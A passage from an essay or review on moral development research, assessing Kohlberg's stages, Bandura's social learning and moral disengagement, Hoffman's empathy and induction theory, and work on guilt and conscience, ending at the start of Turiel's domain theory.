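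The evidence for a fixed order is weaker for the highest stages. Few people reached stage 5, so the evidence that it follows stage 4 comes from a small number of cases. Kohlberg stopped scoring stage 6 while developing the new manual, because he and others had failed to find people who consistently reasoned at that stage and he had decided that his dilemmas could not distinguish it from stage 5. From then on, scorers counted all postconventional answers as stage 5, and stage 6 remained in the theory as an ideal.

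### Do people have one stage?

The same research gives a rough measure of how consistently people reason. Across nine dilemmas, participants reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time. Crain considers this fairly consistent, since some of the boys would have been moving from one stage to the next. That is reasonable, but about a third of the reasoning was still at other stages, even though the dilemmas were all hypothetical and the interviewers and questions were similar throughout.

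Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton argued in 2005 that people are much less consistent outside the interview. In their own research, people reasoned at lower stages about everyday problems such as driving after drinking than about Kohlberg's dilemmas. Krebs and Denton concluded that adults keep the simpler ways of reasoning and use whichever suits the situation and their purpose. For example, a man who appeals to universal human rights when discussing Heinz may justify driving after drinking by saying that the police never stop anyone on that road. On this view, people make moral judgements largely to get themselves and others to uphold forms of cooperation that benefit them.

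John Gibbs, who co-wrote the 20-year study, replied for the Kohlbergians in *Should Kohlberg's Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality Be Replaced With a More Pragmatic Approach?* (2006), calling the proposal "at best premature". He agreed that Kohlberg's model was inadequate, as many of Kohlberg's successors already did, but thought Krebs and Denton had not properly considered attempts to repair it. The main one was James Rest's suggestion that stages are schemas, general patterns of moral thinking of which a person may use several. Gibbs also argued that Krebs and Denton had underestimated the connection between people's stages and their behaviour, including what they do in a sudden emergency.

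A Kohlbergian could add that the interview is meant to find the best reasoning someone can manage, and that everyday lapses no more refute it than mistakes in shops refute a maths test. This defence would preserve the claim that people develop new abilities in order, but not the claim that a single stage organises all of a person's moral thinking, which Rest's proposal also gives up. That second claim, the structured whole, has fared worst of the four. An interview score is evidence of what a person can understand and argue when asked to think carefully, but a much weaker guide to how she will reason about her own affairs.

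Snarey and Samuelson are more favourable to Kohlberg here. They consider it well established that the stages are structured wholes, and cite brain scans in which higher- and lower-stage reasoning went with different patterns of activity. But different thoughts may produce different activity whether or not a person reasons at a single stage, so the scans are weak evidence that people do.

### Are the later stages better?

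If later stages incorporate earlier ones, people should understand arguments from the stages they have left behind but find them inadequate. When Rest presented adolescents with arguments from different stages, they understood the lower-stage reasoning but disliked it. They preferred the highest-stage arguments they heard, whether or not they fully understood them.

Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements typical of different stages by moral sophistication. The participants put them in the order that Kohlberg's theory predicts. This is good evidence that people recognise the order, and the Russian students make the result harder to dismiss as a product of Dutch education. It is weaker evidence about whether each stage contains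 the one before it, because people can often tell that one argument is more sophisticated than another without being able to say whether it contains the other.

Kohlberg also made a philosophical claim, that later stages are more adequate ways of deciding what is right. His highest stage closely follows Kant and Rawls. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, many philosophers resented the suggestion that research had confirmed Kant and refuted his rivals. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effect on everyone's welfare, can accept all of Kohlberg's interview data and still deny that respect for persons is the final standard.

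I think the philosophers are right about this. Interviews can show that most people learn to think about society after they learn to think about friends, and that they then see the wider view as an improvement. But interviews can't settle whether it is an improvement, because that depends on moral arguments. Since nobody could reliably find stage 6, Kohlberg's case for putting it at the top was philosophical from the beginning.

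### The sequence in other cultures

Kohlberg argued that moral reasoning can develop in the same way in societies that teach different things, because his stages describe how people reason, whatever their beliefs. Suppose that one society discourages fighting and another expects a boy to fight when someone insults him. At stage 1, a child in the first society says that fighting is wrong because you get punished, and a child in the second says it is fine because you don't. Years later, at stage 4, they still disagree, but the first now says that there would be anarchy if everyone fought, and the second says that society would break down if nobody defended their honour.

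Researchers tested this in places as different as Turkey, Taiwan, Kenya and the Bahamas. In a 1985 review, John Snarey found stages 1 to 4 in virtually all cultural groups, as he and Samuelson later summarised it. He found some principled reasoning in all complex societies with elaborate systems of education, including India, Japan and Taiwan. Gibbs, Snarey and colleagues reviewed the question again in 2007. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural Considerations of Kohlberg's Theory* cites both reviews to support the view that people go through the stages in the same order but at different rates.

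However, few people anywhere reach the final stage. Crain describes an earlier review, from 1980, which found that most urban middle-class adults in the United States reached stage 4 and a small percentage used some stage 5 reasoning. Results were fairly similar in cities in other countries. In isolated villages and tribal communities, adults rarely reasoned beyond stage 3.

Kohlberg attributed villagers' low scores to village life, for which stage 3 reasoning is usually adequate. People who deal with each other face to face can rely on affection, reputation and concern for one another. A young person who moves to a city finds that these count for little among strangers, and begins to see the point of impersonal laws. This explanation fits his view that people develop when their current ideas fail them, and it does not imply that villagers are less intelligent. Low scores may also reflect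 less schooling. Cities have more schools, and schooling gives people practice in defending a general position to a stranger, which the interview demands.

The more serious worry is that the scoring manual recognises only some kinds of principled reasoning. Kohlberg expected mature people to put individual rights above law and custom, and critics point out that this ranking fits badly with cultures that put the group first. Snarey and Samuelson, who are sympathetic to Kohlberg, concede that research outside the West and among American minorities has found genuine ethical principles that his theory and manual leave out. Sachdeva and colleagues make a related complaint that the whole field has mostly studied culture to find and test universal principles.

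I would therefore accept that the sequence is universal for stages 1 to 4, though most of the cross-cultural studies compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time. The evidence for the postconventional level is much less clear. If a village elder reasons from a principle that the scoring manual does not list, the scorer may put him at stage 3 or 4, and his interview will then count as evidence that villagers rarely reason from principles.

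## Learning right and wrong from models and sanctions, from 1961

Kohlberg's interviewers recorded what people said Heinz should do. Thirty years earlier, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May had studied what children actually do, by giving schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie or steal with no apparent risk of being caught. Their Character Education Inquiry ran for five years at Teachers College, Columbia University, and they published the results between 1928 and 1930. Maller, in *General and Specific Factors in Character*, called it one of the most extensive pieces of research in its field. A child who cheated in one situation was often honest in another. The correlation between any two situations was only about 0.20, so honesty in one accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in the other.

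This is hard to reconcile with the idea that children have a general trait of honesty, but it fitted the view of psychologists who thought that behaviour depends on what a child has learned to expect in each setting. If a girl's teacher punishes copying but nobody minds when she cheats at cards, she will probably be honest in class and cheat at cards.

However, a low correlation between single tests doesn't rule out a general trait of honesty. One act is a poor sample of someone's conduct, just as one question is a poor test of their maths. If any two honesty tests correlate at 0.2, children's totals over ten tests should correlate at about 0.7 with their totals over ten others. *High consistency of cheating and honesty in early childhood* (2024) reports a much more stable pattern among young children. So a theory has to explain why honesty varies so much between situations, and probably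 also why some children are more honest overall than others.

### From rewards to imitation

The simplest learning theory relies on reinforcement, which is any consequence that makes a behaviour more likely to happen again. Punishment makes it less likely. Skinner thought children learn moral values this way. *The Effects of Three Kinds of Influence upon the Moral Judgments* (Utech, 1971) quotes a 1960 passage in which Hans Eysenck applied a similar idea to conscience. A child who is slapped often enough for hitting becomes anxious at the thought of hitting, and the anxiety spreads to similar acts. This would explain how she could hold back when no adult is watching. It is a crude account of internalisation, the process by which a standard first enforced by others becomes one's own.

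One weakness of this theory is that a consequence can only affect something the child has already done. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford, thought that children learn a great deal by watching other people, which he called observational learning. According to LibreTexts' *1960s*, he divided it into four parts: the child has to pay attention to what the other person (the model) does, remember it, be able to do it herself, and have some reason to.

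Psychologists already knew that children copy an adult who is in the room with them. Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961), in *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, tested whether they would still do so somewhere else after the adult had gone. The participants were 36 boys and 36 girls aged three to five from Stanford's nursery school. The researchers matched them on how aggressive they usually were, then divided them into three groups of 24.

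Each child in the first group sat in a corner making pictures while an adult across the room attacked a large inflatable doll called Bobo. The adult sat on the doll and punched its nose, hit it with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it, saying things like "Sock him in the nose". The second group saw an adult play quietly with construction toys, and the third saw no model. An experimenter then slightly annoyed all the children by letting them start playing with very attractive toys and then taking the toys away. Afterward, each child spent 20 minutes in another room with a smaller Bobo, a mallet and plenty of other toys.

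Of the 24 children who had seen the attack, 22 repeated some of its unusual features. About 70 per cent of the others never did. According to Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning*, boys who had watched a man averaged 25.8 imitative acts of physical aggression, and girls averaged 7.2. After watching a woman, boys averaged 12.4 and girls 5.5. Nobody had rewarded the adults or the children, so the imitation is hard to explain if all learning requires reinforcement.

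The man who played the male model also scored the sessions, and he could often tell which group a child had been in. But the acts were easy to recognise, and a second observer, who scored half the children, agreed closely with him. A more serious limitation is that Bobo was a toy, so hitting it harmed nobody. The groups also did not differ in ordinary punching of the doll. The experiment therefore showed that children pick up new ways of being aggressive, and perhaps that they take an adult's example as permission, but not that they came to think it was right to hit people. Some of the boys disapproved of the woman's behaviour, and one remarked that "Ladies are supposed to act like ladies."

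Children also learn from what happens to the model. Macmillan's *The Classic Bobo Doll Experiment* describes a later experiment in which children watched a film of an adult attacking the doll. They were much less likely to copy him if they saw him punished than if he got sweets or nothing happened. This is vicarious punishment, since someone else suffers the consequence. When Bandura offered the children rewards for showing what the adult had done, the difference disappeared. Those who had seen the punishment had learned the behaviour just as well, but had chosen not to perform it.

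Vicarious rewards don't always work. In *The Impact of Peer Observational Learning on Honesty Following a Transgression*, children who saw another child praised for honesty later confessed to their own misdeeds no more often than a control group. One null result doesn't show that praise is useless. Children may need more than one example, or a stranger's compliment may matter little to a child who expects to get into trouble.

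### Changing children's answers to Piaget

Copying an attack on a doll is very different from making a moral judgement, so in 1963 Bandura and Frederick McDonald challenged Piaget directly. According to Utech, they read children 12 pairs of stories like the one about the broken cups. They chose 48 children who mostly judged by intentions and 36 who mostly judged by damage, and gave each child more stories to judge alongside a woman who always used the opposite standard. Afterwards a different experimenter took the child to another room and presented new stories with no model present.

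The children tended to adopt the woman's standard and to keep using it after she left. Approval from the experimenter made no difference to children who had seen the model. Children who got approval for the new kind of answer but saw no model did not change significantly.

The most awkward result for Piaget's theory was that the model influenced both groups about equally. He thought that children come to care about intentions by cooperating with other children over several years. His theory gives little reason to expect that one session with an adult could have a similar effect, and even less to expect that a child who already judges by intentions would go back to judging by the number of cups broken.

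Philip Cowan and three colleagues replied in 1969. They said that Bandura and McDonald had treated Piaget's account as two rigid stages with a boundary at about seven, although he allowed for a good deal of variation in age. They also had three complaints about the method:

- Many of the children were already changing. On average, about a fifth of their answers before the experiment used the standard that the model was going to teach.
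- The final test came immediately after the session with the model, so it could not show whether the change would last.
- Bandura and McDonald recorded only which character the child thought was naughtier, and ignored the child's reasons.

Cowan and colleagues then repeated the experiment with these problems corrected. They included children who clearly used one standard, tested some of them two weeks later and analysed their explanations. The results were nearly the same, as Bandura soon pointed out.

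The replication shows that the effect was more than a brief change in which name the child gave, but not that the children understood the stories differently. A child can copy both an adult's choice and her explanation. Most children who judge by intentions also know that fifteen broken cups are worse than one. If an adult keeps treating the damage as decisive, such a child may conclude that the question is about damage. Piaget thought that children defer to adults, so he could accept that an adult might change their answers. To show that a child had lost the idea that intentions matter, Bandura would have needed a harder test, such as whether she still applied that idea when a friend hurt her by accident.

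Utech's own experiment comes closer to separating understanding from imitation. He tested 100 children between six and ten from Lutheran schools in Chicago. The model sometimes explained her answers and sometimes only gave them, and the final test came three weeks later. Children again moved in both directions, but those who started by judging according to damage moved further. The model's explanations helped these children adopt the intention standard, but did not make the other children more likely to adopt the damage standard.

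Giving a reason helped more in one direction than the other, which is not what we would expect if children simply copied whatever they heard. They seem to have found "he didn't mean to" a better reason than "he broke more cups", as a cognitive theorist would expect. Yet the model also changed answers without giving reasons, which a theory based only on reasoning cannot easily explain. Utech thought each side had some support, which seems fair.

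### What adults do and what they preach

Rushton (1975), summarised in Florida Tech's *Children & Generosity*, tested whether 140 children aged 7 to 11 shared more after seeing someone behave generously or after hearing a speech about why they should. The example worked better and increased generosity immediately. Florida Tech reports that the effect remained when he retested the children some weeks later.

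This makes it unlikely that the children were only trying to please an adult who had just given money away. It also gives parents who lecture about sharing some reason to worry. But generosity is well suited to learning by example, because a child can see someone donate but cannot see someone decide not to steal.

Experiments like this are valuable because most studies of how adults influence children are only correlational. A kind child may have learned from kind parents, inherited their temperament, or made it easier for them to be kind. Rottman (2020) makes the same point, but sees substantial experimental evidence that models can affect children's helpful behaviour. Theories of empathy and guilt later addressed how parents explain and enforce rules at home.

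### Standards that people apply to themselves

Bandura's social cognitive theory, which he set out in 1986 and developed in 1991, explains why people don't act differently every time their company changes, as they would if only models and sanctions controlled behaviour. Children build their own standards from what parents, friends and other people do, approve of and punish. Bandura (2020) writes in *How Teachers Can Encourage Moral Behavior* that these standards then guide behaviour.

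Suppose a shop assistant gives a girl too much change. She notices that she is about to keep it and compares this with her own standard of honesty. She expects to feel ashamed if she keeps the money and pleased with herself if she gives it back. Bandura called these reactions self-sanctions. They guide her behaviour, as a watching parent did when she was younger. Bandura explains that although the shame would come later, anticipating it can affect her now.

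The theory holds that standards have social origins, but it also gives reasoning and emotion a role. In his Lawrence Kohlberg Memorial Lecture to the Association for Moral Education, Bandura complained that theories of moral reasoning stop too early. He argued that "the regulation of humane conduct involves much more than moral reasoning" (Bandura, 2002). On his account, the girl acts on her judgement because she cares about living up to it. This is one explanation of the judgement–action gap, since a person can judge correctly and still keep her self-sanctions from taking effect.

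### Eight ways to avoid self-reproach

Bandura called this moral disengagement. People rarely decide to abandon their standards. They describe what they are doing in a way that makes the standards seem not to apply. He identified eight ways of doing this, and Stanford News reported in 1991 that he placed them at four points in the process of self-control. A child who has pushed another child off a swing could use any of them:

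| What she reinterprets | Mechanism | What she might say |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification | "I was protecting my little brother." |
| The act | Euphemistic labelling | "We were only messing about." |
| The act | Advantageous comparison | "At least I didn't kick him, like Sam does." |
| Her responsibility | Displacement of responsibility | "Sam told me to." |
| Her responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | "Everyone was pushing." |
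| The harm | Minimising or ignoring the consequences | "He wasn't really hurt." |
| The victim | Dehumanisation | "He's an animal." |
| The victim | Blaming the victim | "He started it." |

Some of these statements might be true. If he did start it, saying so is ordinary moral reasoning, and an observer who calls it disengagement has already decided that she was in the wrong. This is a problem for questionnaires, which usually ask people how much they agree with general statements of this kind.

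People with higher moral disengagement scores tend to be more aggressive. Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel (2014), in *Moral Disengagement Among Children and Youth*, combined 27 samples totalling 17,776 participants aged 8 to 18. The average correlation between disengagement and aggression was 0.28, so each accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation was stronger in adolescents than in children. It was also stronger when both measures came from the same source, such as a child reporting on her own attitudes and behaviour, so part of the correlation may come from how people fill in questionnaires.

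We cannot tell from the meta-analysis whether disengagement or harmful behaviour comes first. Bandura thought that disengagement makes harmful acts easier, but a boy who often hits people needs more excuses and may have learned them afterwards. Both probably happen, because an excuse that relieves guilt after one fight can make the next one easier.

Even so, Bandura's theory accounts well for the kind of variation Hartshorne and May found. A girl may have one standard of honesty and apply it in class, where she expects to feel guilty if she cheats, but not at cards, where she tells herself that everyone cheats. Krebs and Denton found that people reason less well about their own drinking and driving than about the Heinz dilemma. The theory can explain this too, since people have more to gain from a bad argument when the case is their own.

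### When children criticise the rules

The theory has more trouble explaining children who reject what adults have taught them. A social learning theorist can reply that children meet many models, and that a girl who criticises her parents' views may have learned to do so from friends, books or a teacher who praises independent thinking. Bandura never claimed that children copy one person exactly. This reply is often good, but unless the theory predicts which model the girl will follow when her models disagree, almost any opinion she ends up with will fit it.

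Bandura could add that children select among the standards they encounter and combine them, but a cognitive theorist would ask how they select. If a girl drops her father's rule because she thinks it treats her brother better than her, the theory must explain how she compares her treatment with his and why the difference seems unfair to her. Models and sanctions also can't easily explain why the children in Zelazo and colleagues' study accepted hitting an animal that enjoys being hit, since they had probably never seen anyone praised for that.

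## Empathy, guilt and conscience, from 1967

In Bandura's theory, shame depends on standards that a child has learned from other people. Martin Hoffman, a psychologist at New York University, thought that children have some moral feelings before they learn any standards. In his theory, a child feels bad when she sees someone suffer, even if no one has taught her to, and parents can use this feeling to teach her moral rules.

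He described five ways in which another person's suffering can arouse empathic distress. Three need hardly any thought. A child may copy a sad face, and feedback from her own muscles makes her feel a little sad. If her mother often held her stiffly when anxious, signs of anxiety in other people may come to upset her. Blood on a boy's knee may remind her of her own fall. The other two ways let her feel for someone she cannot see. They are language, when she hears or reads about someone's trouble, and perspective-taking, when she imagines being in his place.

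In *Development of Empathic Distress*, Hoffman (2000) describes mature empathic distress as fairly complicated. An adult knows that her distress is a response to someone else's misfortune and that people can hide what they feel. She also quickly forms an idea of what caused the trouble. Infants know none of this, so Hoffman thought that empathic distress must change as they come to understand other people.

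Newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry. Towards the end of her first year, a baby who sees another child fall may bury her head in her mother's lap, as if she had been hurt herself. Early in her second year she knows that the other child is the one in pain, but she assumes he wants what she would want, so she may fetch her own mother even when his mother is standing beside him. Late in that year she starts to realise that his feelings may differ from hers, and brings him his own teddy bear. Much later she can think about a person's life beyond the present moment. She may feel sorry for a boy with a fatal illness even while he is laughing, and eventually for whole groups, such as the poor.

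Once a child can tell a boy's distress from her own, she begins to want to relieve his as well as hers. Hoffman called this sympathetic distress. What she feels next depends on whom she blames. She may get angry on the boy's behalf if someone else hurt him, but if she did it, she feels guilty and wants to put it right.

### How induction works

Young children often don't notice that they have hurt someone, or are too angry to care. Hoffman thought parents matter most at these moments. Suppose a four-year-old has pushed Ben off the swing. Her father takes her hand and says, "Look at Ben. You pushed him, and he's crying because he hurt his hands. Go and see if he's all right."

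Taking her hand puts some pressure on her, which Hoffman thought necessary because otherwise she might not listen. If her father shouted, she might be too frightened to think about Ben. Pointing out the tears arouses her empathic distress, and telling her that she caused them turns it into guilt. Going over to Ben gives her a way to relieve the guilt.

After many such episodes she remembers the general pattern, in which she pushes someone, they cry, she feels bad and she makes up for it. The next time she wants the swing, the thought of pushing brings back some of the guilt. Hoffman also proposed that she will remember what her father told her longer than she remembers that he said it. The rule then seems like her own idea, which is how Hoffman explained internalisation.

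Her father could instead have threatened to take her home. Hoffman called this power assertion, and it makes her think about what will happen to her. Or he could have said he doesn't like being with girls who push. This is love withdrawal, and it makes her worry about losing his affection. Either might stop her pushing while he is there, but neither connects the rule with Ben.

Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein compared these three kinds of discipline in 1967, in a study of seventh-graders and their parents. They scored guilt in the children's endings to stories about wrongdoing, asked the children for moral judgements, and had classmates name those who were considerate. In middle-class families, the children who did better on these and similar measures tended to have mothers who used induction often and power assertion rarely. Love withdrawal made little difference. Hoffman and Saltzstein found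 few significant links for fathers or in working-class families, which is a problem for a theory about how children in general become moral.

Their measures of discipline also relied on families' own reports. In a questionnaire that Weigel adapted from theirs, parents imagined three situations and said how often they used each of 20 practices. Such answers partly reflect how parents like to see themselves.

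Later studies found similar associations. *Moral development and discipline encounter in delinquent and nondelinquent adolescents* compared 26 delinquents with 40 nondelinquents and found that the delinquents' parents used less induction. *Parental discipline and externalizing behavior problems in early childhood* studied 238 children aged three and a half and found that induction, warmth and less physical punishment generally went with better moral self-control and fewer behaviour problems.

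The child could instead be influencing how the parents discipline, since a child who easily feels sorry for people is easier to reason with. Hoffman replied in *Moral internalization, parental power, and the nature of parent-child interaction* (1975) that discipline constrains the child much more than the child can constrain the parents, so internalisation is more likely to be an effect of discipline than a cause of it. This is a good reason to expect that parents have some influence, but it doesn't establish how much of the correlation their influence explains.

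Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow objected in 1994 that researchers had concentrated too much on the parent's technique. They argued that a child internalises a value only if she perceives the parent's message accurately and then accepts it. The girl at the swing might fail at either point. She might think her father means that she can have the swing back once she has said sorry. Or she might understand his message and reject it, because Ben pushed her first and her father didn't see. Whether induction works therefore depends on the child's age and temperament, what she did, and how she gets on with the parent.

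Hoffman could agree with much of this, since he also thought that the child has to be paying attention. But this account gives the child's own interpretation a larger role than he did. It also allows for children who reject their parents' rules, which theories based on models and sanctions did not easily do, but it still has to explain how a child decides that a rule is unfair.

### Concern in the first year

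Hoffman thought that children cannot feel concern for others until about the middle of their second year, when they begin to recognise themselves in mirrors. Davidov, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues write in *Concern for Others in the First Year of Life* that this timetable assumes younger infants cannot tell themselves from other people, and that they get upset at someone else's distress because they mistake it for their own. There is some evidence against both. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* describes experiments in which infants distinguished recordings of their own cries from those of another baby. Infants might hear that difference without understanding that the other baby is unhappy, but they are less confused than Hoffman supposed.

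Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler observed 37 infants at home for *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011). Developmental Science's *Is Empathy Learned--or Are We Born with It?* (2012) describes how each mother pretended to hit her finger with a toy hammer and later to bump her knee. She acted hurt for a minute each time and avoided looking at her child, so as not to invite a response. The infants also watched a video of a crying baby.

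Infants showed modest concern for others in distress, and tried to work out what was wrong, before their first birthdays. Both responses increased gradually. Few infants became distressed themselves, although in Hoffman's theory this is the typical reaction in the first year. Infants rarely tried to help until the second year, but those who had shown more empathy in the first year, particularly at 10 months, helped more later.

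The sample was small, and most of the families were white and fairly well off. Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *Caring babies*, followed 165 Israeli infants from 3 to 18 months. They counted an infant as concerned if she looked sober or sad, or furrowed her brow, while attending to the victim. Infants showed this concern from three months. It grew only modestly with age and levelled off in the second year, while helping increased rapidly. Infants who showed more empathy at three to six months also made more attempts to help at 18 months.

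Concern may start to grow again after that, or may never fully stop growing. In *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy*, Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues studied 409 pairs of twins and found that their average empathy rose between 14 and 36 months.

In 2025, *Early empathy development* compared infants in Uganda and the UK, where mothers had different attitudes to raising children. A few infants in both countries tried to comfort someone at nine months, earlier than most research had found. Such early comforting does not seem to depend on one style of parenting, though evidence from two countries cannot establish that it is universal.

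It is hard to know what a three-month-old's furrowed brow means. She might just be puzzled by how oddly her mother is acting. Puzzlement is less likely to be the whole explanation given the link with later helping, although babies who pay close attention to people might become helpful toddlers for other reasons. Speidel, Orlitsky and colleagues (2026), in *Developing kind emotions in caring environments*, find growing evidence that empathy begins in infancy, but note that some researchers still think it begins between 18 and 24 months. Researchers disagree partly over how much an infant must understand about another person before her reaction counts as concern.

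Hoffman was probably wrong about when concern begins and about whether it develops in distinct steps, but his description of how helping changes has held up better. Speidel and colleagues report that 18-month-olds mostly help people with practical tasks and need more prompting to help someone who is upset, whereas 30-month-olds help an upset person more readily. Toddlers between 18 and 25 months are also more likely to help a person who has been harmed even when she shows little emotion for them to copy, so they must be responding to what happened to her. If concern begins earlier than Hoffman thought, that would also fit his account of induction, because parents could draw on a child's concern as soon as they began to discipline her.

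### Sympathy and personal distress

A girl who cannot bear to hear her brother crying might comfort him, or she might go and play in another room. The psychologist Nancy Eisenberg distinguishes sympathy, which is sorrow or concern for another person, from personal distress, which is anxiety or discomfort that makes people focus on themselves. Both can begin with empathy. *Emotion, Regulation, and Moral Development* (Eisenberg, 2000) discusses Daniel Batson's suggestion that people in personal distress help only when helping is the easiest way to feel better, and leave if they can easily do so.

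Researchers have looked for signs of sympathy and personal distress in children's faces, heart rates and behaviour while they watch someone in need. Children who show sympathy tend to help more, while those who show personal distress help less, or no more than other children. But when toddlers had caused the other person's distress themselves, the more upset they were, the more they helped, perhaps because they felt an early form of guilt.

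Children who feel more sympathy tend to behave more prosocially, but the relationship is often modest, and it weakens when different people report on a child's feelings and behaviour. Most of the evidence is correlational, but *The influence of empathic concern on prosocial behavior in children* reports an experiment in which five- and six-year-olds behaved more generously towards someone after being led to feel empathy for that person. This makes it more likely that the feeling itself has an effect.

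More empathic distress is not always better. An observer can find the distress so painful that she stops thinking about the victim, a problem Hoffman called over-arousal. *Individual differences in empathy‐related responses in early childhood* (2026) uses his term "egoistic drift" for this shift of attention. Whether it happens seems to depend on how well a child can manage her emotions. In a study of six- to eight-year-olds that Eisenberg describes, children with poor self-regulation had little sympathy however strong their emotions were. Among children with at least moderate self-regulation, those with stronger emotions were more sympathetic.

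Reasoning also matters. Miller and colleagues (1996) found that children who both felt sympathy and gave reasons that referred to other people's needs helped a distressed child most.

These studies are mainly about helping, but a theory of moral judgement also needs to link empathy to judgement. Du, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between theory of mind and moral sensitivity*, tested 130 Chinese four- and five-year-olds. Children with a better theory of mind and more empathy were also more sensitive to moral violations. Empathy statistically accounted for some of the link between theory of mind and moral sensitivity at four, and all of it at five. This fits the idea that understanding someone's feelings affects moral judgement partly by making the child care about them. But the researchers tested each child at only one age, so they could not tell which ability came first.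 Children also scored a point for empathy if they said they felt the same as a cartoon pig, and a child might have worked out that this was the right answer.

### Conscience and the broken toy

Guilt is harder to study than sympathy because researchers can't ethically wait for toddlers to hurt each other badly, and toddlers can't say much about how they feel. Grazyna Kochanska and her colleagues therefore staged a mishap. An experimenter showed the child a toy, said it was special to her and asked the child to be careful with it. The toy was rigged to fall apart as soon as the child touched it. Observers then recorded whether the child looked away, squirmed or seemed upset. Afterwards the experimenter brought back an undamaged toy and assured the child that the mishap had not been the child's fault.

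In a 2002 study, Kochanska's team did this when children were 22, 33 and 45 months old. More fearful children showed more guilt, and those whose mothers relied more on power assertion showed less. Children who showed more guilt were also less inclined to break rules when they were older.

But a toddler who squirms might be ashamed, or afraid that the experimenter will be angry. Eisenberg suspects that what looks like guilt at this age is a mixture of guilt, shame and fear. In adults, shame involves feeling bad about the whole self and leads people to hide, while guilt concerns a particular act and leads them to apologise or repair the damage. Guilt therefore seems the more useful moral emotion. However, she warns that many researchers define guilt partly by the wish to make amends, so their finding that guilty people want to make amends follows partly from the definition.

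Temperament also affects which kind of upbringing works. Kochanska followed children from toddlerhood to the age of five and reported in 1997 that, for fearful toddlers, gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience. A mild reprimand makes such a child uneasy enough to pay attention, but not too frightened to listen. Gentle discipline made little difference to fearless toddlers, and harsher discipline was no solution, since it tends to make children angry. The fearless toddlers developed a stronger conscience if they had a secure and responsive relationship with their mothers.

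Kochanska described this as a relationship in which mother and child respond readily to each other's signals and enjoy being together. A child in such a relationship wants to cooperate, so she willingly accepts her mother's rules and follows them when her mother is out of the room. Speidel and colleagues report that well-coordinated exchanges between parent and child in the first year predict empathy in childhood and adolescence.

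This differs from Hoffman's route to conscience, because the child may never think about a victim. To test conscience, Kochanska's team left children alone with attractive toys that their mothers had told them not to touch, or gave them a chance to cheat at a game. A child who leaves the toys alone has internalised her mother's rule, but touching them would not have hurt anybody. We therefore learn more from these results about how children come to follow rules willingly than about how they come to see some acts as wrong.

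### Wrongdoers who feel good

Young children often know that an act is wrong without expecting the wrongdoer to feel guilty, which may seem surprising if guilt is what makes moral rules matter to them. Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian told children aged four, six and eight about a character who gives in to a temptation to do wrong. *When Being Bad Feels Good* (Moore, Tam and Allen, 2024) reports that by the age of four, 98 per cent of the children knew that stealing was wrong, but 80 per cent of those children expected the thief to feel good because he had got what he wanted. Psychologists call such a character the happy victimiser. At about six or seven, children usually start to expect wrongdoers to feel bad, although some older children and adolescents still expect them to be pleased.

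Nunner-Winkler concluded that young children know moral rules but don't yet feel bound by them. She followed 213 children from age 4 to 22 and found that their moral motivation generally grew stronger. Her critics reply that asking children how a thief feels tests their understanding as well as their motivation. The thief got what he wanted but also did something wrong, and a four-year-old may find it hard to think about both.

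The question is also about someone else, and a child might reasonably suppose that a boy who steals sweets is the kind of boy who enjoys it. Monika Keller and colleagues found in 2003 that children were less likely to expect happiness when they imagined themselves as the wrongdoer. In Tina Malti and Tobias Krettenauer's meta-analysis of 42 studies, with over 8,000 participants aged 4 to 20, those who expected wrongdoers to feel bad behaved less antisocially (d of about 0.39), and the link was stronger when they predicted their own feelings.

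Moore and colleagues add that age did not change the relationship between children's answers and antisocial behaviour. Malti and Krettenauer took this to mean that the answers reflect lasting differences between children more than immaturity. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the sharp change in answers at about age six, unless the stories measure both.

The finding is a problem for the view that children judge stealing wrong because they imagine how guilty they would feel. It is less of a problem for Hoffman, since a child can feel sorry for the victim and still think that the thief is happy. (Whether adults with psychopathy, who feel little guilt or empathy, make ordinary moral judgements is a separate dispute.)

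### Empathy for people close by

A more general objection is that people feel more empathy for friends, relatives and people like themselves than for strangers, and more for someone in front of them than for someone far away. If moral judgement followed empathy, it would have the same biases. In 1995, Batson and colleagues told students about a very ill child on a waiting list for treatment and let them move her up, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. Of the students encouraged to imagine her feelings, 73 per cent moved her up, compared with 33 per cent of the others.

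The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that moral judgement often does not follow empathy. Most people think it wrong to kill a healthy man so that his organs can save five dying patients, although they presumably feel more empathy for the patients than for him.

Hoffman accepted that empathy is biased, but thought people can partly correct for this by imagining a stranger as a member of their own family. Some evidence supports the idea that sympathy can spread in this way. Eisenberg describes a study in which people who had felt sympathy for one member of a stigmatised group had better attitudes towards the group weeks later.

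Hoffman's main answer was that empathy needs moral principles. A principle such as "help those who need it most" applies to anyone, so it can direct a person's concern to people she would otherwise overlook, and steady her when one victim's suffering would overwhelm her. In return, empathy gives her a reason to care about the principle. He thought the two become connected when a child learns a principle while feeling for a victim, as she might during induction.

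This is a reasonable answer, but it means that people cannot work out whose needs should come first through empathy alone, so Hoffman has to rely on reasoning for that. People can also hold the principle without following it. The students who moved the sick child up the list agreed with the others that this was less fair.

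## How children tell moral rules from conventions, from 1975

A child may think that touching a forbidden toy is wrong only because her mother said so. She may think the same about pushing another child off a swing, or think that pushing would be wrong whatever her mother said. In the mid-1970s Elliot Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, began asking children questions to distinguish these two attitudes.

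Piaget and Kohlberg had both assumed that young children do not distinguish moral rules from conventions, which hold because a group or an authority has adopted them. To a child at Kohlberg's first stage, hitting a classmate and breaking a dress code are both wrong because they lead to punishment. Both theorists thought children learn the difference only later. Turiel thought that children develop separate kinds of knowledge about moral rules and conventions from early on. He called these domains, and his approach became known as social domain theory. Forbes and colleagues explain that the domains exist side by side, unlike Kohlberg's stages, which replace one another.

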